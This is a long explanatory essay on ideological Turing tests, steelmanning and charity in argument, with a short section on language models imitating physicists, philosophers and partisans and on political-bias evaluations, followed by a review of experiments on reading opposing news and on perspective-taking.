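Testing whether judges agree with an answer can give a different result from testing whether they can tell its author from a real adherent. Many people who eat meat agree that factory farming is cruel, so a vegan's agreement with that sentence is weak evidence that its author understands veganism. And a vegan who gave up animal products because of a religious vow might offer a reason that few other vegans share. That reason would fail a test of agreement, though readers might well recognise its author as a vegan. A test of indistinguishability is therefore closer to what Caplan had in mind. It also eases Somin's problem, since a voter can recognise someone as a libertarian while disagreeing with their kind of libertarianism.

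Live questions can take an imitator beyond a prepared list. Suppose someone posing as a vegan has learned that vegans object to cruelty and worry about the climate. A judge asks whether they would eat oysters, which have no brain, or meat grown from cells in a factory. Vegans disagree about both, so the impostor can't memorise a correct answer and has to know which considerations a vegan would find relevant and which answers would sound odd coming from one. Mastroianni suggests making the test harder through interaction and longer statements, though he wonders whether judges would know what to ask.

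That is a reasonable worry. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges asked questions in Finnish and tried to tell a person from a language model, a program that learned to write from a huge amount of text. Over 36 games, they were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The researchers point out that such a score could come from good mimicry or poor judging, and that we can't tell which from the score alone. The results from Mastroianni's readers are ambiguous in the same way.

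One way to separate the two is to compare judges who know the framework with judges who don't. When Collins posed as a gravitational-wave physicist, only the physicists could tell who was fluent, so the questions evidently tested knowledge that only insiders had. In Mastroianni's study, Democrats were no better at spotting fake Democrats than at spotting fake Republicans. Either the statements contained no clues that only a Democrat would notice, or typical Democrats are not good enough judges. Expert judges, such as party activists or theologians, might notice more. But an impostor who fails to satisfy a theologian may still understand what most churchgoers believe, so the choice of judges depends on whose framework the imitator is trying to learn.

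Researchers also have to decide whether to edit the text. Brand and colleagues put every reason into the first person and deleted insults. One writer had called opponents of vaccines "idiots" who think they will become magnetic or have trackers in them, but raters saw only a first-person statement of that belief. A test of content needed this change, since raters would otherwise have known who was speaking. But contempt is one of the things most likely to expose an impostor, so removing it makes him look more fluent than he was. Unedited text, however, lets readers judge by features that have little to do with understanding a party. One reader who tried the online version of Mastroianni's test picked out a statement as real because it was long and rambling and included a local anecdote.

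### Slogans or understanding?

Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* describes a pass as a sign that someone understands the opposing ideology "on a deep level". One of the first readers of Caplan's proposal already doubted this. He objected that a person can parrot an argument without understanding the premises from which opponents start. Brand and colleagues are also more cautious, and call the ability to mimic others' beliefs necessary but not sufficient for productive disagreement. They deliberately asked for reasons people *would* give, and not for good ones, so a writer could do well by knowing which slogans are most common. (Someone who is steelmanning, by contrast, looks for the strongest argument, whether or not opponents use it.)

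Failing a test this easy is more informative than passing it. A person who cannot write three reasons that vegans accept has not learned much about veganism, although an occasional failure may be bad luck with the raters. Someone who passes may be able to do little more than repeat the reasons, like the student in the first section who could repeat that heavy bodies belong at the centre of the universe.

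The philosopher Michael Hannon describes a more demanding kind of understanding in *Empathetic understanding and deliberative democracy* (2020), which EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test* cites. He argues that political deliberation is valuable because it helps people understand each other empathetically, and that this is worth having even when it doesn't bring them closer to the truth. Roughly, understanding someone empathetically involves seeing why their reasons move them, as well as knowing what the reasons are. A man who enjoys steak can write "I don't want animals to suffer for my dinner", and every vegan who reads it may agree, but he may still have no idea how anyone could feel this strongly enough to turn down a meal at a friend's house. None of the experiments measured empathetic understanding. The link with kinder views of opponents offers little indirect evidence of it on veganism,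 where the link nearly vanishes when the researchers use the fairer mark.

A pass is much better evidence when the imitation is long and has to cover new situations. A reader of Caplan's post gave the example of Ken MacLeod, a Scottish science fiction writer whom he described as a Trotskyite. MacLeod's novels include libertarian characters who argue as libertarians do, and several of the novels have won the Libertarian Futurist Society's annual prize. A novelist has to decide what such characters would say about events in an imaginary society that no pamphlet covers. However, MacLeod could choose the events, and the Libertarian Futurist Society knew his politics and was judging novels rather than trying to expose an impostor.

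In 1978, Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, posed as a white supremacist over the telephone so convincingly that the local Ku Klux Klan wanted him to lead its chapter. (A white colleague went to the meetings.) Stallworth had to answer live, could not choose the questions, and had a strong incentive to get things right. But unlike Caplan's voters, the Klansmen were not looking for an impostor. His case also shows that a person can speak a group's language fluently without sympathizing with its views.

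### Language models as impostors

Language models are trained on much of what each side writes, and researchers have begun giving them versions of these tests. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, used a survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is. The participants had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The researchers had a model answer as each participant in turn, given a physicist's field, seniority and kind of work, or a philosopher's position in the debate.

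On a typical statement, the model's average was 8.4 points away from the real physicists' and 8.9 away from the philosophers'. These results came from GPT-3.5, an old model, but GPT-4 and the small GPT-5-nano did about as well with the physicists. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera say this was not a Turing test, because it had no conversation and no judge, though they expect a judge would probably fail to tell the model's answers from real people's.

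Their own figures give some reason to doubt that. On a combined score for realism, the real physicists were 4.3 points above the real philosophers but 7.7 points above the imitation physicists, so by this measure the philosophers would have passed as physicists better than the model did. The model's answers also clustered around an average where people's were spread out or bunched at one end of the scale, and its personas were more consistent than people are. The model reproduced the views of a typical physicist but not the variation among physicists, and someone who knew many physicists might notice.

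Other studies have tested models on cases they are less likely to have memorised. People tend to judge a news headline more accurate if it suits their own party. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT 5.2 posed as partisans and reproduced 86% of this gap. Another model, Gemma, reproduced 36%, and a third, Llama, showed no sign of it. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Bialy had seven models apply the theories of the political philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick to a society of sentient geometric shapes. One model showed a sophisticated grasp of the theories, while others gave confused or generic answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models cannot simulate people in situations too unlike their training text. The best results with headlines and triangles suggest that this limit depends a good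 deal on the model, although applying Rawls's theory to triangles is easier to check than predicting what a human follower of Rawls would say about them.

Models can exaggerate, too. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models that imitated partisan social media users drifted towards polarised positions. For *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025), Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues trained a small model on Reddit arguments. Raters gave its replies 3.87 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.71 for real users' replies. But there were only 16 raters, and they judged how human the replies seemed, not whether a real partisan would endorse them. A reply may seem human and still caricature a view, and in heated discussions the model's replies became increasingly extreme.

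The AI company Anthropic uses the ITT as a standard of political even-handedness. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude models should be able to pass the test by describing each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". The evaluation published with this standard instead compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on political topics, each pair written from two opposing perspectives. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, against 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

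This is a sensible check for favouritism, but a model that gave equally detailed caricatures of both sides could also do well on it. To learn whether conservatives recognise their views in Claude's account, Anthropic would have to ask conservatives, and have them rate statements by other conservatives for comparison.

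## Steelmanning: strengthening an opponent's argument

Someone who passes an ideological Turing test may have reproduced an opponent's argument with all its faults. Steelmanning means repairing those faults by building the strongest argument for the opposing position, whether or not its holders would argue that way. The word is a play on "straw man", a weak version of an opponent's argument. Steelmanning is a good way to find out whether a position might be right, but it doesn't reliably show what the position's holders think.

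### Rapoport's rules

The idea is older than the word. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), the game theorist Anatol Rapoport observed that debaters want to convince each other, but that people who feel threatened stop listening. He proposed three principles for removing the threat:

- *Show opponents that you have understood them*, by stating their position to their satisfaction. Rapoport took this from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers.
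- *Find the "region of validity" of their position*, the circumstances in which they are right. Someone who says that competition improves a service may be right about restaurants and wrong about fire brigades.
- *Assume that they resemble you.* Look for their faults in yourself, and for your own good qualities in them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned these principles into instructions for critics in 2013. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reprints his four steps:

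1. Restate the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List any points of agreement, especially unusual ones.
3. Mention anything you have learned from the target.
4. Only then criticise.

Dennett's first step is to restate a position accurately and in a way its holder prefers to the original. The holder still judges whether the restatement is right, whereas someone who steelmans an argument doesn't need the holder's approval and may not get it.

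Dennett offered the steps to keep critics from caricaturing their opponents. In a passage reprinted in *Seven Tools for Thinking*, he warned that critics who are sure an opponent is confused somewhere tend to interpret the argument uncharitably, which gives them easy targets that are usually irrelevant to the real issues.

The rules are hard to follow. One critic, whose paper Rapoport had commented on, agreed with the principles but complained in *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961) that Rapoport's comments fell well short of them. The rules also don't suit every dispute. By 1968 Rapoport himself thought them mostly irrelevant to opposing the Vietnam War. Sunstein (2026), in *The Ethics of Argument (with special reference to the Rapoport Rules)*, argues that academics and judges should follow them by default, partly because readers are more likely to trust a critic who does. But he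 adds that praise may make little sense as a response to a plain mistake of fact or to bad faith.

### Two principles of charity

The principle of charity in philosophy began as a rule for working out what people mean. Neil Wilson, who named it in the late 1950s, imagined a man called Charles who says, among other things, that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and was married to Boadicea. An interpreter should take "Caesar" to mean whoever makes most of these statements true. So Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

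Textbooks on critical thinking have a different principle, a rule of debate that critics should choose a strong reading when the words of an argument allow several. Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity*, defends the principle about meaning and criticises the rule of debate. Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, explains the paradox that being charitable to one side of a dispute can make the other look worse. Suppose Ann says that minimum wages don't cost jobs, and Ben names a town where one did. If a listener charitably takes Ann to mean that they *usually* don't, Ben has missed her point, but if she meant that they never do, he has refuted her.

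Steelmanning goes further than either principle. A charitable critic chooses among the readings the speaker's words allow, while someone steelmanning an argument may add premises the speaker never thought of.

### Three versions of an argument for drug trials

A discussion on Econlib in June 2021 helps show how a steelman differs from a fair restatement. The economist David Henderson had written a post against steelmanning. Henderson often criticised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a reader called Dylan complained that he answered only elementary arguments for its rule that companies must show a drug works before selling it. Henderson asked for the two or three strongest arguments.

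Dylan, who holds the view, replied that most drugs don't work and that only clinical trials can show which ones do. He argued that without a gatekeeper, companies would be unlikely to run good trials, and ineffective drugs would flood the market because even experts are easily persuaded that a drug ought to work. Doctors also prescribe too unevenly for anyone to learn much from their patients' results, especially when a drug's effect is small.

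Charley Hooper, Henderson's co-author, tried to paraphrase Dylan's argument. Patients would pay for useless drugs, he wrote, and many would have false hopes and miss out on better treatment. He objected that a cancer drug might win approval by moderately helping 23% of patients, which would still leave the other 77% paying for a drug that gave them false hope. Dylan replied that the paraphrase missed the key worry, and took the blame for not having stated it outright. The worry was that, without controlled trials, researchers would not learn enough to make better drugs in future. On this view, Hooper's example supports trials, since researchers could look for what the 23% have in common and run another trial on similar patients.

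After this correction, Hooper could have restated Dylan's argument fairly by writing that ordinary prescribing cannot show which drugs work, and that companies will not run good trials unless someone makes them, so medicine will improve more slowly. Dylan would probably have accepted this. Hooper's actual paraphrase described what a useless drug costs the person who buys it, but left out three of Dylan's five points, the ones about how anybody finds out whether a drug works.

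*An outsider's improvement.* Hooper also objected that companies would run trials even without the FDA, because trial results help them sell drugs to hospitals and doctors. An economist could revise Dylan's argument to answer this objection. When a trial shows that a promising approach fails, much of the benefit goes to rival companies, which can avoid the same mistake without paying for a trial. So companies will run fewer trials than would be worthwhile for society as a whole, even if no buyer is fooled.

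Dylan never gave the improved argument, which is stronger against Hooper. But it also supports a different policy, because a government could pay for the missing trials without keeping any drug off the market. Dylan might not mind, having accepted in theory that a private body could do the FDA's job. Other defenders of the FDA might reject the improved argument because it makes the agency's power to block drugs unnecessary.

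### Reasons that no opponent has given

The people who hold a position may not have found the best argument for it, so anyone who wants to know whether it is true has a reason to look for better ones. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, compares this to writing software. When a colleague suggests a change to his code, Davis often fixes the suggestion before using it, and nobody finds this odd. If he rejected every flawed suggestion, he would miss problems that his colleague had half noticed. He treats flawed criticisms of his ideas the same way. He cites Steven Kaas, who wrote in 2008 that people who only want to be on the right side refute their opponents' arguments, while those who want to produce truth repair them.

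Davis admits that he could not pass an ideological Turing test as a believer in Islam or in extrasensory perception. This doesn't bother him much, because his time is limited and he would rather learn about the world than about other people's beliefs. He doesn't expect his critics to pass a test on his views either, because this requirement would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes.

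One reader of Henderson's post thought that nobody could change their own mind by steelmanning. People have presumably already considered the best argument they know against what they believe, and found it too weak. If they treat what an opponent says as a version of that argument, they will never hear anything new. This objection is a good reason not to steelman from memory. But Davis starts from what the critic said, and he may be able to combine it with something he knows to make an argument that neither of them had before.

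Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, gives the example of a friend who advises a sad person who doesn't much like dogs to get one. The friend talks about how joyful dogs are, which is unconvincing, but also mentions that a dog lying nearby makes the house feel less empty. From this, the sad person realises that a cat would help. For Addison, the strongest version of an argument is the one that seems strongest to the person building it, since that person is the one trying to learn. He compares a steelman to fan fiction, which takes someone else's characters wherever the new writer wants.

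### Bensinger's criticism

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger (2022) thinks people should steelman much less often. He recommends that people in most arguments focus on learning about the subject, trying to pass each other's ITT, and looking for "cruxes", the points that would change someone's mind. By passing an ITT he means describing someone's beliefs and reasoning correctly, even if one can't imitate their jargon.

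Bensinger's main objection is that what a person believes is a question of fact. Someone who replaces another person's mistaken belief with a more plausible one gets this fact wrong, and makes the mistake harder to notice and correct. He would rather people said openly that they wanted to discuss something else, which the other person's statement had reminded them of.

People are often unhappy with steelmanned versions of their arguments. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, as saying that such versions of his own arguments rarely resemble his views. Bensinger also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a steelman is usually weaker than the real argument, if the holder had a good one. Yudkowsky sees a use for steelmanning when someone has met an idea only in a bad popular version, such as the alternative-medicine writer Deepak Chopra's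 account of quantum mechanics, and does not know what a competent person would say.

Bensinger objects even more strongly to "charity", because people use the word for both friendliness and accuracy, and a critic can show one without the other. People also say "that's uncharitable" to dismiss a criticism without offering a better interpretation. To keep friendliness and accuracy apart, he suggests practising steelmen that deny the original claim. For example, the best argument related to "homeopathy works" may be that patients feel better after a long talk with someone who listens, which attributes none of the benefit to the pills.

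Henderson, writing on Econlib, objects to what steelmanning does to a conversation. Suppose someone says that a higher minimum wage has no downsides for low-paid workers, and Henderson replies that some will lose their jobs. He could then offer the person a better argument, based on monopsony. An employer with little competition for workers can hold wages down, so a minimum wage may raise pay without job losses. Henderson prefers not to, because this would imply that the person wanted a higher minimum wage whatever the reasons, and it might give them a rationalisation. He recalls a talk at which a questioner was nodding along to his answer, but seemed to lose interest after a friend of Henderson's interrupted to say that there were better arguments.

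Another reader replied that people often give a poor version of an argument they have vaguely in mind, so offering a better one isn't necessarily an accusation. Dylan had also noticed a weakness in answering only what opponents say. A writer with many readers can choose which of them to answer, and bad arguments take less time to answer.

Bensinger is right that a steelman is a bad report of what someone thinks. This doesn't count against Davis, who wants to use the improved argument and doesn't need to attribute it to anyone. Davis agrees that some people who think they are improving an argument make it worse, and that they should try an ITT first. The two still disagree, mostly about how often each exercise is useful, and each offers only his own experience as evidence.

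### Improving Copernicus in Ptolemy's terms

Bensinger's criticism is most serious when the two sides have different frameworks. People usually build a steelman from their own concepts and judge its strength by their own standards. They are in effect translating, which can fail where the two sides classify things differently.

A follower of Ptolemy, for whom the sun is a planet and the earth is not, would find it absurd that "planets travel around the sun". A helpful one might repair the statement by saying that Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn travel around the sun, while the sun and the moon travel around a stationary earth. The astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed this system in the 1580s. It gives the same relative positions as a Copernican system with matching orbits, and its supporters don't have to explain why nobody feels the earth move. By an Aristotelian's standards it is a better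 theory than Copernicus's. But it leaves out Copernicus's claim that the earth is a planet, and so removes the reason to ask what else the earth and Mars have in common.

Stevens calls this kind of improvement *egocentric charity*, in which the interpreter looks for a reading that gives the *interpreter* a strong reason. In its opposite, *emic charity*, a name Stevens takes from anthropology, the interpreter looks for what makes the argument strong from the arguer's point of view. Stevens reports the philosopher Trudy Govier's worry that charity may erase what is different about the other person. Yitzhak Melamed similarly criticizes historians of philosophy who refuse to believe a great thinker held a view they find crazy. They protect the thinker's reputation but lose a chance to learn about a very different way of seeing the world. Kuhn would have made this mistake if he had defended Aristotle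 as a clumsy forerunner of Newton.

### Improving a view from within

Emic charity has its own fault, according to Stevens. Someone who asks only why an argument convinces the other person is studying that person and has stopped asking whether the argument is any good. The same could happen to someone who practises only for ITTs. Stevens therefore recommends asking both questions, usually by first learning the arguer's point of view and then looking for a version of the argument that might persuade oneself. Interpreters who do this will notice if they can't make the argument persuasive to themselves without changing what it says, in which case they have found a real objection.

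A builder who is fluent in the other framework can also make improvements that a translator would miss. Copernicus had the earth move around its circle at a constant speed, unlike the other planets. Johannes Kepler reasoned that if the earth really was a planet, its speed should vary as theirs did, and this correction helped him work out the orbit of Mars. He could not have reasoned this way from Tycho's version, in which the earth stands still. Kepler believed Copernicus, but a fluent unbeliever could have made the same argument, because it requires only knowing what follows from calling the earth a planet.

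Fluency takes time, though, and Addison admits that he often stops at a steelman because passing an ITT is harder. An easier safeguard is to ask opponents what they mean. Pruś and Sikora (2023), in *The Dialectical Principle of Charity*, set out steps that people can follow during an argument to make sure they understand each other. Stevens points out that this works only if the interpreter suspects a misunderstanding, and that arguers cannot always explain themselves better the second time. Dylan was able to explain himself better, but only after Hooper had put the wrong paraphrase in writing.

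### Choosing between them

People who need to predict, persuade or negotiate with opponents should aim to pass an ideological Turing test, because they have to know what those opponents think. So should anyone reporting a view to others. People deciding what to believe or do should steelman, whether or not anyone holds the improved position. For example, a voter deciding whether to support a higher minimum wage should consider employers' monopsony power even if no campaigner mentions it.

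People can do both exercises in one conversation if they say which one they are doing. Addison suggests trying to understand the other person while they are present and playing with their ideas afterwards. Yudkowsky advises saying something like "I disagree with your reason for this, but I'll grant it for a different reason; is that enough to move on?" The other person may answer that it isn't, because a later step depends on the original reason. In the argument about drug trials, someone could grant Hooper's version, that patients lose money and hope to useless drugs, and propose warning labels. Dylan would have to say no, because a label might protect the buyer, but researchers would not learn from it which drugs work.

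## Whether reading or imagining the other side changes minds

Few people will spend years learning a rival framework. The usual advice is to do something much easier, either following some people you disagree with or imagining their point of view. Researchers have tested both suggestions in large experiments. Reading the other side's news seldom changes people's positions or makes them hold those positions more strongly. Imagining someone else's point of view does not help people work out what that person thinks, and can make them less open to an opponent's arguments.

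These experiments use three treatments. *Exposure* means reading or watching material from the other side. *Perspective-taking* means imagining another person's point of view from what one already knows, and *perspective-getting* means learning it by asking that person or listening to them. Any of these could affect the accuracy of people's judgments about what others think, their feelings about the other side, or their own beliefs about the issue. A Democrat who reads the *Wall Street Journal* for a month might learn why Republicans want lower taxes, dislike them a little less, and still want higher taxes.

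### A month of opposing tweets

For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account for Democrats retweeted conservative politicians, commentators and organisations 24 times a day, and the one for Republicans retweeted liberal ones.

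At the end of the month, Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative than those who had not, on a seven-point scale of policy views. Democrats were 0.02 points more liberal, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The Republicans' shift is an example of backfire, in which people who encounter an opposing view move further away from it.

Bail and colleagues also give a much larger figure, 0.60 points, for Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the tweets. This looks like evidence that closer reading caused more backfire, but most of the increase is arithmetic. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group were so attentive. If they accounted for the group's whole average shift, each must have moved by about

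0.12 ÷ (53/316) ≈ 0.7 points,

which is close to the published estimate from a fuller statistical model. The calculation assumes that the tweets had no effect on anyone who read them less carefully. The safer conclusion is that the offer made Republicans more conservative by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Bail and colleagues could not tell why this happened. The Republicans may have argued against the tweets in their heads and convinced themselves. They may also have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or more women and members of ethnic minorities, whom the liberal account retweeted. The tweets came from prominent political figures and organisations, which are more polarised than ordinary voters, so reading their tweets for a month is a poor way to learn how an ordinary opponent thinks.

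### News in a Facebook feed

Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested a gentler treatment on many more people. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users took a survey. At the end, Levy offered a random third of them subscriptions to liberal outlets such as MSNBC, and another third subscriptions to conservative outlets such as Fox News. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey.

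Levy measured affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower than people offered outlets from their own side. Levy estimates the effect on those who subscribed at 0.06 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between their feelings towards the two parties shrank by about one degree. Among Americans overall, this gap had grown by between 4 and 11 degrees from 1996 to 2016.

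Opinions on political issues and politicians hardly changed. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect bigger than 0.8% of the difference between liberals and conservatives.

Levy tested several explanations for why participants' feelings changed but their opinions did not. The largest change was in how difficult they found it to see things from each party's point of view. Levy suggests they learned some of the other party's arguments, and so could see why it held its positions, but did not find those arguments very important. They did not learn many more facts about current events, come to see the opposing party as less extreme, or turn against their own party, as they might have if the new outlets had simply criticised it.

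Levy models this by treating an opinion as a weighted average of several beliefs, which the two parties weight differently. Suppose Maria judges a tax cut 90% by what it does for the poor and 10% by what it does for investment. An article convinces her that it would help investment more than she had thought, by 5 points on a ten-point scale. Her opinion of the tax cut rises by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. For a neighbour with the opposite weights, the same change in belief would raise it by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. Maria can now see why he supports the cut, and may like him better for it, but she will probably still vote against the cut.

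This explanation fits the results, but Levy did not ask anyone to state the other party's arguments. People may find it easier to see an opponent's view and still get it wrong.

Levy's results differ from those of Bail and colleagues partly because participants in Levy's study had more freedom. "I didn't force anyone to read anything," Levy said in the AEA's *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021). A conservative who found MSNBC infuriating could scroll past it, whereas the Twitter users in Bail and colleagues' study earned extra money by answering questions about the tweets. Levy also thinks people may find opposing politicians more upsetting than opposing news outlets. The added exposure in Levy's study was also tiny. In the first two weeks, people offered opposing outlets saw about 31 more posts from them, while the average user without an offer saw more than 2,300 posts of all kinds.

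### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla gave people much more exposure to the other side. As they told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative channel, and very little CNN, which conservatives tend to distrust. They asked who would watch CNN for money, then paid a random selection of those who agreed $15 an hour to do so for four weeks in September 2020, shortly before a presidential election. These viewers had to pass quizzes on the programmes, and on average got 12.4 of 15 questions right.

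CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that the study had roughly 800 participants, 92% of them Republicans. The paid viewers watched nearly six hours of CNN a week. Afterwards they were 10 percentage points less likely than the others to believe that Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot, and 13 points less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more police if Biden won. Their ratings of Donald Trump fell by 3 degrees out of 100. But they did not change party or their attitudes to race, climate change or policing, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted.

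Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel leaves out news that would hurt its own side or help the other. Fox covered the Abraham Accords, Trump's agreements between Israel and several Arab states, about fifteen times as much as CNN, while CNN gave far more time to his failures over Covid-19. People who switched from Fox to CNN heard about events that Fox had hardly mentioned. They also became more likely to doubt that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, though they thought no better of CNN.

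On this explanation, viewers changed their minds where their usual source had left out information. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version that appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, likewise reports that viewers learned about the subjects CNN covered and became more moderate on them. Most of these beliefs are peripheral to a political framework. A Republican can learn that Trump's rallies took few precautions against Covid-19 without reconsidering what government is for. Viewers who switched channels gained some facts and missed others, because CNN filters its coverage too, and they went back to Fox once the payments stopped.

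### How common is backfire?

Most later attempts to find backfire have failed. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for it in three experiments on contentious issues and concluded in 2018 that it is the exception. Levy found no sign that backfire was cancelling out persuasion among people of different ideologies. In another 20 experiments on political persuasion, no group moved away from the information it received, whatever its members' background or earlier opinions, and most moved a little towards it.

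One team deliberately chose conditions likely to make reading the other side backfire. For twelve days they paid liberals to read political articles on Breitbart and two other very conservative sites, and conservatives to read Mother Jones and two other sites on the far left. Among the 784 people who finished the study, those who had read the articles did not become more extreme on policy or more hostile to the other party than those who had not. This was true even of strong partisans. The readers' written comments may explain this. For five of the six sites, more than half the readers reacted neutrally or positively, and fewer than one in ten used uncivil language. One Democrat came away from an article by the conservative writer Ben Stein with slightly more respect for Trump.

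Some of the evidence comes from outside the United States. In Ghana, researchers randomly assigned commuter minibuses to play pro-government, pro-opposition or neutral live talk radio, or no radio. Passengers who heard the other side's station became more moderate.

The two sides do not always respond alike. In *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022), Democrats who spent a week with a news feed that included Fox became less convinced that Fox was unfair, but Republicans' views of MSNBC did not change in the same way. Bail and colleagues may have found a real effect that depends on using politicians' tweets, or on paying people to keep reading posts that annoy them. They warned against assuming that opposing views increase polarisation everywhere, and later results suggest that exposure to such views usually does not increase it.

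### Imagining what someone else thinks

People trust perspective-taking much more than it seems to deserve. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described tests of social understanding to 336 people and asked whether trying to adopt the other person's perspective would improve performance. About two-thirds thought it would, and only 16% thought it would make people less accurate.

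Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments. Participants had to read emotions from faces or postures, spot fake smiles and lies, or predict the opinions and tastes of strangers and romantic partners. The researchers told randomly chosen participants to imagine themselves in the other person's place. Overall, this made them slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The instructions tended to make people rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. For example, long-term couples tend to have similar opinions, so a man who assumes his wife agrees with him will often be right. If he tries to imagine how she differs, he may invent differences.

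Everyone in the experiments had to think about other people, including those without special instructions, so these results do not show that doing so is useless. The instructions just gave participants no new information.

Assuming that other people agree with you is a bad strategy when they are opponents, so opponents might seem to be a different case. If researchers asked Democrats to predict Republicans' views only on issues that divide the parties, any reminder that Republicans think differently would improve their scores. Eyal and colleagues avoided such tests because a person can pass them without gaining any insight. In real disputes the reminder could even do harm, because research cited by Levy shows that Americans already think members of the other party are more extreme than they really are.

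### Imagining an opponent's reasons

Perspective-taking can also make people less receptive. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*, Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker recruited 484 people from Reddit and asked how strongly they supported universal health care. Each then read about a supposed partner, a 22-year-old white man from Ohio, whose politics and opinion on health care were the opposite of their own. Everyone wrote an argument he might give, but half first spent time thinking about his intentions and interests and picturing his life.

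People who pictured the life of someone on the other side and wrote an argument for his view were less receptive to that view afterwards, and changed their own less, than people who only wrote the argument. The result was the same with another 998 people.

The researchers attribute this to a clash of values. Catapano says that participants wrote arguments an opponent might really use. But these arguments appealed to the opponent's values, which the participants did not share. A conservative who pictures a young progressive might write that health care is a human right and remain unmoved, whereas one who just looks for an argument might write that people would start more businesses if they didn't depend on an employer for insurance. In a further experiment, where the opponent shared the participants' values, taking his perspective made them more open to his view.

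This is a problem for anyone who hopes that ideological Turing tests will bring people together. An argument that opponents would recognise as their own may be the one least likely to persuade the person imitating them. This also helps explain the appeal of steelmanning, since people who steelman usually look for reasons they find persuasive themselves. But the people in these experiments had only a few lines of information about their opponent. Someone who knew an opponent's values well might understand why he held them, and the experiments did not test that case.

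### Asking and listening

Asking people what they think gives a much more accurate picture of their views than imagining their perspective does. In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues tested 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, while others spent that time asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

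| Preparation | Average error on a 7-point scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The people who asked were not simply repeating answers, because their partners had talked about their opinions without giving numbers. They got far more right than people who had imagined their partner's day, but the last column shows that both groups thought they had done about equally well. Someone who sincerely believes he understands his opponents may therefore only have imagined what they think.

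Asking a partner about half the statements improved predictions only for that half. The researchers used statements that had little to do with one another, so knowing a partner's view of one didn't help predict their view of the next. This limit should matter less to someone learning a framework, because the beliefs in a framework are connected. For example, someone who learns why an Aristotelian thinks a void is impossible can work out what he will say about an infinite universe.

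Asking may also have changed what people believed. Partners' own opinions had an average correlation of 0.44 when they had discussed all 20 statements, compared with 0.31 when they had discussed none. Eyal and colleagues think the questioners may have shifted their opinions towards their partners'. The difference was barely significant, though, and people are probably more willing to agree with a spouse than with a political opponent.

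Kalla and Broockman published three field experiments in 2020 in which canvassers talked with nearly 7,000 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. When the canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, prejudice and opposition to inclusive policies fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. Their later experiments compared several ways of using stories, and the evidence was strongest for perspective-getting, in which people hear about the experiences of someone from the group being discussed.

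Unlike Levy's news subscriptions, these conversations changed voters' positions as well as their feelings. But the voters heard about other people's lives rather than learning how a rival framework fits together. After hearing what an immigrant has been through, a voter may decide to support her and still be unable to say how supporters of open borders think about citizenship.

### The missing experiment

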